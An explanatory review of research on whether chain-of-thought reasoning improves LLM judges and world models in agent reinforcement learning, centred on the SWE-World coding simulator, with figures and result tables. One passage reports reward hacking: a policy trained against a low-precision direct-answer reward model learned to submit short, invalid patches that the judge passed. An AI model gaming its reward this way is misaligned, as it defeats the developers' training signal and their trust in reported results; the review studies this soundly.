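# When does chain-of-thought reasoning improve judgement and prediction in agent training?

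## What judges and world models do, and what reasoning first adds

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or clicking through an application, reading the response each time before it acts again. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Real software usually supplies both the scores and the responses to the agent's actions, but other language models increasingly do so instead. A *judge* is a model that scores or compares outputs, and a *world model* predicts what the environment returns after an action. Both can answer directly, or they can first write a *chain of thought*, which is text that works through the problem. Writing it takes extra time and computing power on every call, so developers need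 to know when it improves the answers.

### One training loop

A software agent might be given a bug report saying that a date function returns the wrong day in leap years. The model being trained, called the *policy*, opens the file, writes a short script that reproduces the bug, runs it and reads the error. It then edits the code, runs the script again and submits a patch. The record of its actions and the environment's responses is called the *trajectory*. A test suite then runs on the patched code, and the attempt scores 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

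A lone score is hard to learn from, because a success may only mean that the task was easy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, call the most common objective for training agents at scale, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives an *advantage*:

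$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the values for groups of five attempts with rewards of +1 and −1. If one attempt succeeds, it gets +1.79 and each failure gets −0.45. If four succeed, each gets +0.45 and the failure gets −1.79. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some versions, including the one Yang and colleagues use, do not divide by the standard deviation. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts earn similar rewards, while not dividing gives less weight to a rare success on a hard question.

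These numbers also show how a judge's mistakes affect training. Suppose one attempt in a group of five worked, and the judge passes a failed one as well. Both get +1.10, so training reinforces the failure as strongly as the success. If the judge instead rejects the one good attempt, the whole group drops out of training.

Researchers accept such mistakes partly because good tests are scarce. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, point out that unit tests taken from real code repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, and that a pass/fail result cannot rank two failed attempts. The larger reason is that execution takes so much machine time. A language model can generate text for many attempts in one batch with little extra time, but each candidate solution must run in its own isolated sandbox, so the machine time needed for execution grows in proportion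 to the number of attempts. Yang and colleagues replaced most execution with a world model's predictions and trained research agents three to four times faster. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) gives the same motive for a simulator that reasons before predicting each state, and Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replace both code execution and the final tests with language models.

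The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, stress scale and control rather than cost. They argue that a simulator can stand in for systems where a real action would be irreversible or the software is proprietary, and that it can produce faults on request, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation.

A substitute brings errors, and Yang and colleagues split them in a useful way. The predicted score equals the true score plus a bias $b$, which survives averaging, plus a random noise $\xi$, which does not:

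$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

They prove that, in their setting, the noise and the bias each add a term to the bound on how far the trained policy ends up from the best possible score, and that further training does not remove the bias term. As a remedy, they still ran about a tenth of the groups for real and used the results to correct the predictions. Averaging scores over several sampled chains of thought reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove the bias of a judge that reliably makes the same wrong argument.

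### The two tasks

*Outcome judgement* maps a finished trajectory $\tau$ to a score, $J(\tau) \in [0,1]$. *Next-state prediction* maps the history so far and the latest action to the next observation. In the notation of *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026),

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

where $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ the actions and observations up to now, and $a_t$ the action just taken.

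In the leap-year example, when the agent types the command that runs the date tests, the world model has to produce the text that would appear in the terminal, including which tests failed, the error trace and the line numbers. The judge scores the whole attempt with one number after it ends. A world model may therefore run dozens of times in a trajectory where the judge runs once.

An observation may also show only part of what changed. Deleting a file changes the environment but may print nothing, so a world model can predict the output correctly and still make a wrong prediction ten steps later, when the agent looks for the file. Some environments also have no single right reply. In examples from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), where the next state is a user's answer, the model reasons about several plausible answers and then chooses one.

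Judges and world models are not always clearly distinct. Yang and colleagues' world model predicts the result of running a complete solution, and the training loop takes a score from that prediction, so the model functions as a judge.

### Answering directly and answering after reasoning

Write $x$ for everything the model receives and $y$ for its answer. A direct answer comes from $p(y \mid x)$. A model that reasons first samples a text $c$ and then answers given both, so its overall answer distribution is

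$$p_{\text{reason}}(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every text the model could write, so developers take one sample or a few. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the verifier wrote 32 separate checks of a mathematical solution, and the score was the average probability of "Yes" across them.

The number of samples matters when chains of thought disagree. Suppose three chains about one trajectory end in success probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.08, and the last is low because that chain mentions a missed edge case, which may or may not be real. The average is 0.66, but a judge that samples only one chain will report near-certain success or near-certain failure, depending on which chain it samples.

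An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what the extra text can add. In a word problem, two streaming services cost $10 *each*, with 20% off for the bundle, and the solution under review charges $8 for the pair. A classifier trained to output a score without writing anything gave this solution 0.999. The verifier that wrote its check step by step recomputed the price as $16, and its averaged score was 0.0015. Writing the check gave the verifier an intermediate result that its verdict could depend on. This is one hand-picked example, so it doesn't show whether written checks help on average.

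### How a score comes out of a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a yes/no verdict, the usual score compares two of them:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has probability 0.60, NO has 0.20 and the rest goes to other tokens, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Shum and colleagues compute their reward this way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the probabilities of all the tokens that can express each verdict. It describes a single sampled YES or NO as a one-bit version of the same score, which loses most of the ranking information and leaves many ties.

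The counterpart on a rating scale is the expected score, $\sum_r r \cdot P(r)$. Suppose a judge gives one answer a probability of 0.2 for a rating of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, and gives another answer 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.1 and 3.7. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) computes its ratings this way in a single pass, without generating any text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the expected score more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases.

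When a judge reasons before rating, it puts nearly all its probability on one rating, so the expected score adds little information beyond the most likely rating. On one benchmark, with scales normalised to run from 0 to 1, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution over ratings was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

The remaining option is to sample several verdicts and average them, so that YES, YES, NO gives 0.67. Three samples allow only four possible scores, but the method works with any model that returns text, and the average reflects some of the uncertainty that a single chain of thought leaves out. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sampled five scores per answer and found that their average agreed with human raters better than the majority, the median or the single most likely output did, whether or not the judge reasoned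 first.

Five measures of a judge's quality recur. Imagine 100 attempts of which 40 succeeded, and a judge that passes 50, 35 of them correctly.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: 35 correct passes plus 45 correct rejections, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded: 35 of 50, or 70%.
- **Recall** is the share of real successes that the judge passed: 35 of 40, or 87.5%.
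- **AUROC** (often just AUC) is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
- **Calibration** is the match between scores and frequencies: if attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the judge is badly calibrated.

Which of these matters depends on how the verifier is used. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUROC differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated. Training with the better-calibrated one produced steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed.

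None of this applies directly to a world model, because its output is free text. Evaluators can either compare the model's prediction with the real observation or let an agent work inside the simulation and see how well the agent does. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does the first, using a judge that grades the prediction on five dimensions.

### Why "no reasoning" is hard to guarantee

A comparison of reasoning with direct answers needs a condition in which the model really does answer directly. Structured output is the simpler of two complications. A judge may have to fill in a test report before it gives its verdict, as the one in *SWE-World* does. The report is part of the required answer, but the verdict depends on it just as it would on free reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar effect in smaller judges, which relied heavily on a chain of thought when naming the better of two answers but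 could largely do without one if they scored each answer first. So an experiment that switches off the chain of thought but keeps the report measures only what free reasoning adds to the report. The total benefit of writing something before the verdict could be larger.

The other complication is that models can still reason when their reasoning mode is off. Many current models are hybrids, with one set of weights and two modes. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the no-thinking mode places an empty reasoning block in the prompt, and the model is then supposed to go straight to its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, used another model to classify what three sizes of Qwen3 wrote in this mode on mathematics and science questions. Between 92% and 100% of the responses still contained reasoning in the visible text.

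Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured the effect more widely, in six models from the Qwen3 family, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. They recorded how often a response contained only the answer, how relevant any other text was to the question, and how often that text contained an explicit inference. Human annotators agreed with the automatic labels for explicit inference 98.8% of the time. The table gives the share of responses with an explicit inference.

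| Answer format | Thinking off (or at its minimum) | Also instructed to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The stricter instruction hardly affected accuracy on yes/no questions, but it lowered accuracy on open-ended ones by about 15 percentage points among the models whose thinking can be switched off completely. Forcing the response to begin with "The answer is" had a larger effect, reducing open-ended accuracy from 83.78% to 32.76% in the four models that allowed it.

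But the open-ended questions were all mathematics, so the table mixes the effect of format with that of subject. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-32B with thinking off, on the same numerical questions written in all three formats. Explicit inference appeared in 86.95% of multiple-choice responses, 90.14% of open-ended ones and 36.90% of yes/no ones. Having a proposed answer to check therefore makes direct answering easier, but when the questions need calculation, more than a third of yes/no responses still contain explicit inference.

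A general-purpose model prompted to answer "without thinking" is more likely to reason anyway when simulating an environment than when judging, because a predicted observation is open-ended and a verdict is a yes/no answer. This would shrink the measured benefit of reasoning for simulation. A model trained on examples that start immediately with the observation should be less affected, though Lei and colleagues tested no such model.

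Developers can prevent a judge from reasoning visibly by reading its verdict from the first token's probabilities without generating any text, but the verdict may then depend on the order of the responses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked judges to compare two responses and reply with exactly one character. On a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 judges with thinking off would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. On those pairs, the first-token probabilities mostly favoured whichever response came first. When the two responses in a pair swapped places, the verdict reversed 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could generate text. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions because the judges were near chance on these pairs either way.

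Training can also undo the no-thinking setting. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, always in no-thinking mode, and tested them on 90 competition problems. The largest model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "actually", increased from 1.3 to 13 per response. Zhu and colleagues also used the original model to measure how closely responses resembled its own thinking mode. The largest model's responses after training scored higher than its original no-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The figures for the smaller models were 86% and 84%.

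The paper also tested whether the old reasoning ability caused the gain, since resemblance alone would not show this. It identified a small set of directions in the 8-billion-parameter model's internal activations that separates the two modes, then reset only those directions to their original values while the trained model was answering. Accuracy dropped from 0.411 to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain. Resetting the same number of directions chosen for their overall variance removed 22%, and a random set had no such effect. The test covered one model and 90 problems with two samples each, so the exact share is uncertain, but the contrast with the controls is large.

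The pressure towards thinking seems to come from GRPO itself. Among attempts at the same question, the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones, and a single update computed from those advantages pushed the model towards its thinking mode. Shuffling the advantages within each group removed this effect. The mechanism is not specific to mathematics, so a judge or world model trained by reinforcement learning with thinking off could drift in the same way wherever reasoning increases its reward and its output format leaves room for extra text. Growing output length during training would be the easiest warning sign to monitor.

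## One software-engineering system tested on both tasks

Sun and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers in SWE-World, their simulated environment for coding agents. They trained separate versions of each model, one on bare answers and one on answers preceded by reasoning, instead of using a thinking switch. They did this for both the world model, which predicts the output of commands, and the judge, which decides whether the final patch works. Reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 13 percentage points but barely changed how well an agent performed with the world model.

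### How SWE-World replaces execution

Running a real software project's tests normally requires a Docker container, an isolated installation of the project with every library it depends on. Containers are awkward to build, but much of a coding agent's work, such as listing a directory, searching for a string or replacing a line, requires only the project's files. SWE-World carries out these actions in a lightweight sandbox that stores the files but cannot run the project. The results are exact because they come from the stored files rather than from a language model.

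Language models handle every step that would otherwise require running the project. When the agent runs a script or a test, the *transition model*, this system's world model, predicts the program's printed output (stdout), error messages (stderr) and exit code, which is 0 for success and nonzero for failure. In one published example, an agent runs a script to reproduce a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The predicted output matches the real output almost line by line, including the assertion error at the end.

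When the agent submits its patch, the *reward model* replaces the test suite. It writes a report on which tests pass, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. A single failure of either kind makes the reward 0, so a patch that fixes the reported bug still gets 0 if it makes another test fail. In the 16,550 tasks that Sun and colleagues collected from GitHub, the average task has about 2 tests for the bug and 42 that check whether the patch broke something else.

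### What the two models receive

| Input | Transition model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the bug | Yes | Yes |
| Written analysis of the bug and its fix | Yes | Yes |
| Reference patch | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's changes | So far | Final patch |
| Command and code to run | The agent's command | The test command and the tests' code |
| List of tests that must pass | No | Yes |

The reference patch is a known correct solution to the issue. The agent never sees it, but the prompts tell both models to compare the agent's changes with it. If the two are functionally equivalent, the models should predict whatever result the reference patch would produce. This makes both tasks easier than working out from the code alone whether a fix is right, and reasoning could have quite a different effect on a judge or world model that has no reference patch.

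The written analysis makes the distinction between reasoning and direct answers less clear, because every version of the two models receives it. Even the direct-answer versions therefore start from another model's reasoning about the task. GLM-4.6, a large general-purpose model, wrote the analysis from the bug report, the reference patch and the tests. In five to ten bullet points, it explains what was wrong, how the fix works and what the tests check. GLM-4.6 didn't see the agent's patch, so the analysis can't determine the verdict. The direct-answer reward model also still writes a test report before its verdict.

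### Writing the reasoning after the answer

To collect training data, Sun and colleagues had agents work on tasks from three public datasets in real containers. They recorded the actual output of each command and the result of the final tests, and kept both failed and successful attempts. For the reward model, they balanced the two so that half of the examples had a reward of 1. The records include no explanation of why the code produced these results.

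A stronger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, supplied the missing reasoning. It received the same inputs as the model in training, plus the true result. Its instructions were to trace the execution step by step as if it did not know the result, to phrase outcomes as expectations and to copy nothing distinctive from the true output. In the leap-year example, it could write that the test for 29 February 1900 should pass because the patch now handles century years, but not that the report lists twelve passing tests. Another language model then discarded reasoning that was invalid or gave the result away.

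The reasoning versions learned to produce the derivation followed by the true result, and the direct-answer versions learned to produce the result alone.

Working backwards from the answer guarantees that every derivation reaches the correct answer, but the teacher might not have reached it unaided. Suppose a test failed because of a library version that appears nowhere in the input. The teacher would have to invent another reason for the failure, and the smaller model would learn to invent reasons too. A filter for leaked answers would not catch this. The problem could well be worse for the transition model, since terminal output contains many more incidental details than a pass or fail result. The paper prints only one teacher prompt, which is written for test reports and rewards, although the paper cites it for both models.

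### The two results

Sun and colleagues tested both models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. To test the transition model, they had an agent based on the language model MiniMax-M2.1 work through the issues with predicted command outputs instead of real ones. They ran the real tests on the agent's patches and reported the *resolve rate*, the share of issues for which the final patch passes all required tests. To test the reward model, they compared its verdicts with real test results on a held-out set of attempts.

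| | Transition model (32B) | Reward model (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 26,000 | 4,000 |
| Measure | Resolve rate of an agent using it | Accuracy of its verdicts |
| Direct answer | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| With reasoning | 56.0% | 71.2% |
| Real execution | 68.4% | 100% |

The reward model's precision also rose substantially. Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much error each task tolerates. An agent can recover from a slightly wrong printout from the transition model, but a single misread test can flip the reward model's verdict. They conclude that reasoning is essential for the reward model and usually not worth the delay for the transition model. Their released models are mostly consistent with this conclusion. The group's public collection, RUC-AIBOX's *SWE Agent Series*, contains a 32-billion-parameter reward model that reasons and a transition model of the same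 size that does not, though both of the 72-billion-parameter models reason.

The direct-answer reward model, at 57.8%, appears to have scored only about three points higher than a judge that passed every attempt. The paper does not state what share of the test attempts succeeded, but we can estimate it from the results of the final 32-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on more data and has a recall of 0.770, a precision of 0.779 and an accuracy of 0.754. For every 100 real successes, that model passes 77, misses 23 and wrongly passes about 22 failures, which makes 45 errors. If 45 errors are 24.6% of all verdicts, there were about 183 attempts for every 100 successes, a success rate of 55%. The figures for the other three judges in the same comparison give the same rate. The three-point margin assumes that the test of reasoning used the same attempts.

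So most of the reward model's useful accuracy came with the reasoning. Large general-purpose models can also do this task without special training, given the same inputs and a prompt to reason first. MiniMax-M2.1 reached 74.0% and GLM-4.7 76.8%, slightly more than the final 32-billion-parameter reward model.

Reasoning helped the transition model only slightly, although there was room for a larger gain. Replacing real outputs with the model's direct predictions lowered the agent's score by 13.2 points, and reasoning recovered 0.8 of them. Model size made more difference: a 72-billion-parameter transition model with reasoning reached 60.2%. Sun and colleagues report no direct-answer version at that size, so the larger model might benefit more from reasoning than the smaller one did.

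### How much the 0.8 points can show

On 500 issues, 0.8 percentage points is a difference of four, 280 solved instead of 276. The standard error of a single resolve rate near 55% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.552 \times 0.448}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. For two independent samples of issues, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points. Both runs used the same issues, which should make it smaller, but by how much depends on the number of issues that one run solved and the other did not. The paper doesn't give that number. If it was 100, with 52 solved only with reasoning and 48 only without, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +5.

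Repeated runs of coding agents vary by about this much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on the same benchmark with three models and two agent frameworks. The resolve rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The SWE-World agent ran at temperature 0.7, but the standard deviation in their study exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output.

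The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, slight harm, or a gain of three or four points, which many developers would want. But it makes a gain near 13 points unlikely. The reward model's improvement is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts in that test, but even with only 200 attempts, a rise of 13.4 points would be almost three standard errors.

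Sun and colleagues also collected 5,700 trajectories from agents working in real containers and 5,700 from agents working in SWE-World, then trained a policy to imitate each set. The policy trained on real data resolved 51.4% of issues, and the one trained on simulated data resolved 52.2%. They call the simulated data comparable to the real data or even better, but the difference is again four issues, which justifies only "comparable".

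A simulator that lowers a working agent's score by 13 points seems to produce trajectories about as good for imitation as real ones. If so, making the simulator slightly more faithful through reasoning may do little for the policy that learns from it. The paper doesn't test this directly, because it trains no policy on trajectories from the reasoning version of the transition model.

### Why the two gains are not directly comparable

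The transition model is scored indirectly, by whether an agent that reads its predicted outputs solves the issue. The agent can run another test if an output looks odd, and it can open files in the sandbox, where the contents are always right. Reasoning could therefore have corrected many of the transition model's predictions without changing which issues the agent solved. Counting how often the predicted exit code was right, with and without reasoning, would test this directly, but the paper doesn't include those counts. The reward model is scored on its own verdicts, so every corrected verdict adds to its accuracy.

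The agent in this test was also strong, with a resolve rate of 68.4% when it had real outputs. The policies that Sun and colleagues trained in the simulator started from much weaker models, and a weaker agent may be worse at noticing a false error message. On the other hand, the transition model's predictions might help the agent find the right fix, because the model has the reference patch. The 13-point drop suggests that errors outweighed any such help.

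The other difference is the amount of training data. The transition model learned from 26,000 examples and the reward model from 4,000. A written derivation shows a model how an answer follows from the code, which might matter most when the model has few examples. With enough data, a direct-answer reward model might learn some of the same patterns from results alone.

Sun and colleagues prepared 21,000 examples for the reward model in both formats, but they report the larger model's accuracy only with reasoning. That accuracy rose from 71.2% with 4,000 examples to 75.4% with 21,000. The direct-answer version would have to gain about three times as much from the extra data as the reasoning version did to reach even 71.2%. That is possible, since a model starting close to chance has more to learn, but the extra data seems more likely to shrink the gap than to close it.

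### Training an agent on the verdicts

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of attempts may still be unsafe to train against, because the policy changes during training and can find the judge's weak points. Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. The transition model supplied command outputs, and the reward model supplied the score. The policy had already learned from successful trajectories. Each update used 32 issues with four attempts at each, and an attempt that ran out of time or turns received half the reward.

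Their variant of GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other three. If all four attempts failed but the reward model wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −1/3.

With the reasoning reward model, the average reward rose steadily and the number of turns per attempt fell gradually. The resolve rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0% for the 32-billion-parameter policy and from 25.6% to 30.0% for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy's gain is 15 issues, which could be noise based on Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements, so it is better evidence that training stayed stable than that it helped much.

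Training failed with the direct-answer reward model. After step 20, or about 2,600 attempts, the trajectories suddenly became much shorter. The policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model passed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the reward model's low precision. The rule about unfinished attempts may have added to the problem, because when the reward model can barely distinguish good patches from bad ones, submitting early is the easiest way to avoid the half reward. The rule did no visible harm with the better reward model.

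This is the paper's most practical evidence for reasoning in the judge, but it comes from one run with a reasoning judge and one without, and the paper gives no resolve rate for the policy that collapsed. It also doesn't report how much data the failed run's reward model was trained on. The final reward models it lists all use reasoning and were trained on 21,000 examples, while the only direct-answer version with a reported accuracy was trained on 4,000. If the failed run used that version, some of the collapse may be due to the smaller dataset rather than the lack of reasoning.

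### Choosing the best of eight attempts

A judge can also improve results without further training the policy. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy makes N attempts at an issue and the judge picks the one to submit. Sun and colleagues generated eight attempts per issue, collected three verdicts on each from the reasoning reward model, and submitted the attempt with the highest average. The resolve rate, measured by the real tests, rose from 55.0% with a single attempt to 68.2%.

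Two earlier verifiers scored much lower on the same attempts. The *R2E-Gym* (2025) verifier reached 59.4% and stopped improving once it had about five attempts to choose from. The other, from Wang's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025), reached 59.6% and fluctuated with more than three. Neither writes anything before it scores an attempt. The *R2E-Gym* verifier compares the probabilities of YES and NO, and Wang's has an extra output layer that predicts a number. Sun and colleagues attribute their model's lead to its simulation of the tests, which makes it work through what the code would do.

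The reasoning reward model also had far more information. Its inputs for selection are the same as for training, so it receives the reference patch, the test code and the list of tests that must pass. The *R2E-Gym* verifier receives only the task description, the trajectory and the agent's patch. Wang's verifier learned to score agent trajectories, and its description doesn't mention a reference patch. A lead of almost nine points is unsurprising for a model that receives the reference patch, and the experiment can't show how much of that lead came from reasoning. A fair test would have given the direct-answer reward model the same inputs and the same eight attempts.

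The earlier verifiers may be at a further disadvantage because the trajectory includes the agent's own comments on its work. *R2E-Gym* examined a wrong verdict and found that its verifier had attended most to passages where the agent said the fix worked. The comments do carry some information, since the score for selecting from 26 attempts dropped from 42.8% to 37.6% when the verifier had only the patch. SWE-World's reward model never receives these comments, so they can't mislead it, whether or not it reasons.

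The voting procedure is also unclear. The paper's appendix gives a temperature of 0 for selection, which should make the three votes nearly identical, so taking three would add little. *SWE-Master* (2026), a companion paper that uses the same reward model, describes the three queries as random samples and breaks ties at random. In that paper, selecting from eight attempts raised a stronger policy's score from 61.4% to 70.8%, and the judge's inputs again included the test cases.

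*SWE-Master* also measured the reward model's accuracy on that paper's attempts. Its table gives 71.6% accuracy and 77.6% precision, but its text swaps the two figures. The table is probably right, because its figures imply that about 58% of the attempts succeeded, which is close to the resolve rates of the policies in the paper, while the text's figures imply 39%. If so, the reward model was about four points less accurate than it had been on the attempts in SWE-World.

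Shum and colleagues found that a judge's skill at selection is a poor guide to how it will behave in training. For SWE-World, it is also more realistic to give the judge a reference patch in training than in selection. Training tasks come from issues that someone has already fixed, so a reference patch and tests are available and a reward model may as well use them. A developer with a new bug has no reference patch, so the 68.2% is not a forecast of what the same judge would achieve there.

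## Judging answers: accuracy with and without reasoning

Reasoning added 13 percentage points to the accuracy of SWE-World's judge, but that judge handled only one kind of task and had a correct patch for comparison. Most judges receive a question and either score one answer or choose the better of two. On these tasks, the gain from reasoning ranges from zero to about 25 points. It is largest where the judge can work out the right answer, as in mathematics, and smallest where the verdict depends on taste or on a policy.

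### From trained scores to written checks

Early verifiers for mathematics were mostly classifiers. Developers took a language model, added a layer that outputs a number, and trained it on solutions labelled right or wrong. *Generative Verifiers*, the 2024 paper behind the earlier streaming-service example, instead trained the model to produce "Yes" or "No" as the next word after the solution, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the verdict is ordinary text, the model can write out its reasoning first. A developer can also sample more written checks for a hard case, whereas a classifier gives the same score every time.

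Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, applied the idea to the individual steps of a solution. A process reward model scores every step, so a search program can abandon a faulty line of work early. Their model, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of the whole solution and labels each step correct or incorrect. In one example, the solution gives the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. ThinkPRM recomputes the area of the full block as 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40. It then writes several paragraphs checking the claim in the second step that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts that step and the rest.

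ThinkPRM is a verifier that writes out its check of a solution. It was made by fine-tuning smaller reasoning models on 1,000 checks written by a larger one, QwQ-32B-Preview. Each check agreed with human labels on every step of the solution, and the set covered about 8,000 labels in all. ThinkPRM was compared with a classifier trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels. On ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on F1, a combined measure of accuracy. It also did better at selecting answers to physics questions (by 8%) and programming problems (by 4.5%), although its training data contained only mathematics. The two models differ in more than the written check, but the classifier had about 90 times as many labels, which should have favoured it.

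However, reasoning models were poor verifiers without training for the task. Khalifa and colleagues found that these models often solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Training on the 1,000 examples fixed most of these problems and raised the smallest model's F1 by more than 70 points.

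Selecting checks only by whether the final verdict was right yielded 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was clearly worse. A check can reach the right verdict through wrong steps, and a model trained on it learns those steps. The derivations used to train SWE-World's judge could have the same weakness.

### The same judge in both modes

ThinkPRM differs from a classifier in its training as well as in its use of reasoning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A hybrid model allows a cleaner test because it can judge the same answers with and without reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports this test for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of paired answers. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, half of them on college-level knowledge and the rest on logic, mathematics and programming.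 RewardBench and RewardBench 2 add ordinary chat, safety and instruction-following.

Across the three benchmarks, reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4%, the middle model's from 82.0% to 86.5% and the largest model's from 82.2% to 87.9%. Most of the improvement was in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little, and in some cases reasoning made the verdicts worse. The prompt for the non-reasoning mode also asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares short written comparisons with long ones and may understate how much reasoning improves on a bare verdict.

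Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether methods that use less compute could replace reasoning. They ran Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench and presented every pair of answers in both orders. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy over the four categories by 10.5 points, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5.

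The average pattern reverses on safety questions, where reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, but the seven examples raised it to 91.7% and a written rubric to 95.3%. A safety verdict depends on a policy about which requests a model should refuse and when a refusal is excessive. The judge can't derive that policy from the two answers, however long it reasons, but it can apply the policy if the prompt states it.

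*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides the most recent figures and the strictest version of direct answering, in which judges had to return a verdict and a probability with no explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ran once with reasoning off and once at medium effort. The tests included 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. In a best-of-16 test, the judge separately scored 16 answers to the same question from 1 to 100, and succeeded if its highest-scored answer was correct. The paper also tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on some of the same tasks.

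The table lists the results by task. The Qwen3-4B rows come from Jayarao and colleagues, and the others come from Subramanian. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Direct answer | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, best of 16 | GPT-5.6 | 61.6 | 87.5 | +25.9 |
| Mathematics, best of 16 | GPT-5.6 | 75.3 | 94.5 | +19.2 |
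| Mathematics and code, pairs | Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 96.1 | +19.0 |
| Broad academic knowledge, best of 16 | GPT-5.6 | 86.4 | 91.7 | +5.3 |
| Basic programming, best of 16 | GPT-5.6 | 85.1 | 80.4 | −4.7 |
| JudgeBench, pairs | GPT-5.6 | 84.4 | 93.1 | +8.7 |
| JudgeBench, pairs | Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 84.0 | +18.4 |
| Instruction-following (LLMBar), pairs | GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 89.6 | +1.8 |
| Instruction-following (LLMBar), pairs | Qwen3.5-4B | 67.3 | 84.7 | +17.4 |
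| Instruction-following, best of 16 | GPT-5.6 | 82.0 | 84.6 | +2.6 |
| Difficult chat, pairs | Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 78.8 | +18.7 |
| Ordinary chat, pairs | Qwen3-4B | 95.1 | 96.1 | +1.0 |
| Safety, pairs | Qwen3-4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | +3.5 |
| Long documents, pairs | GPT-5.6 | 81.3 | 82.7 | +1.4 |

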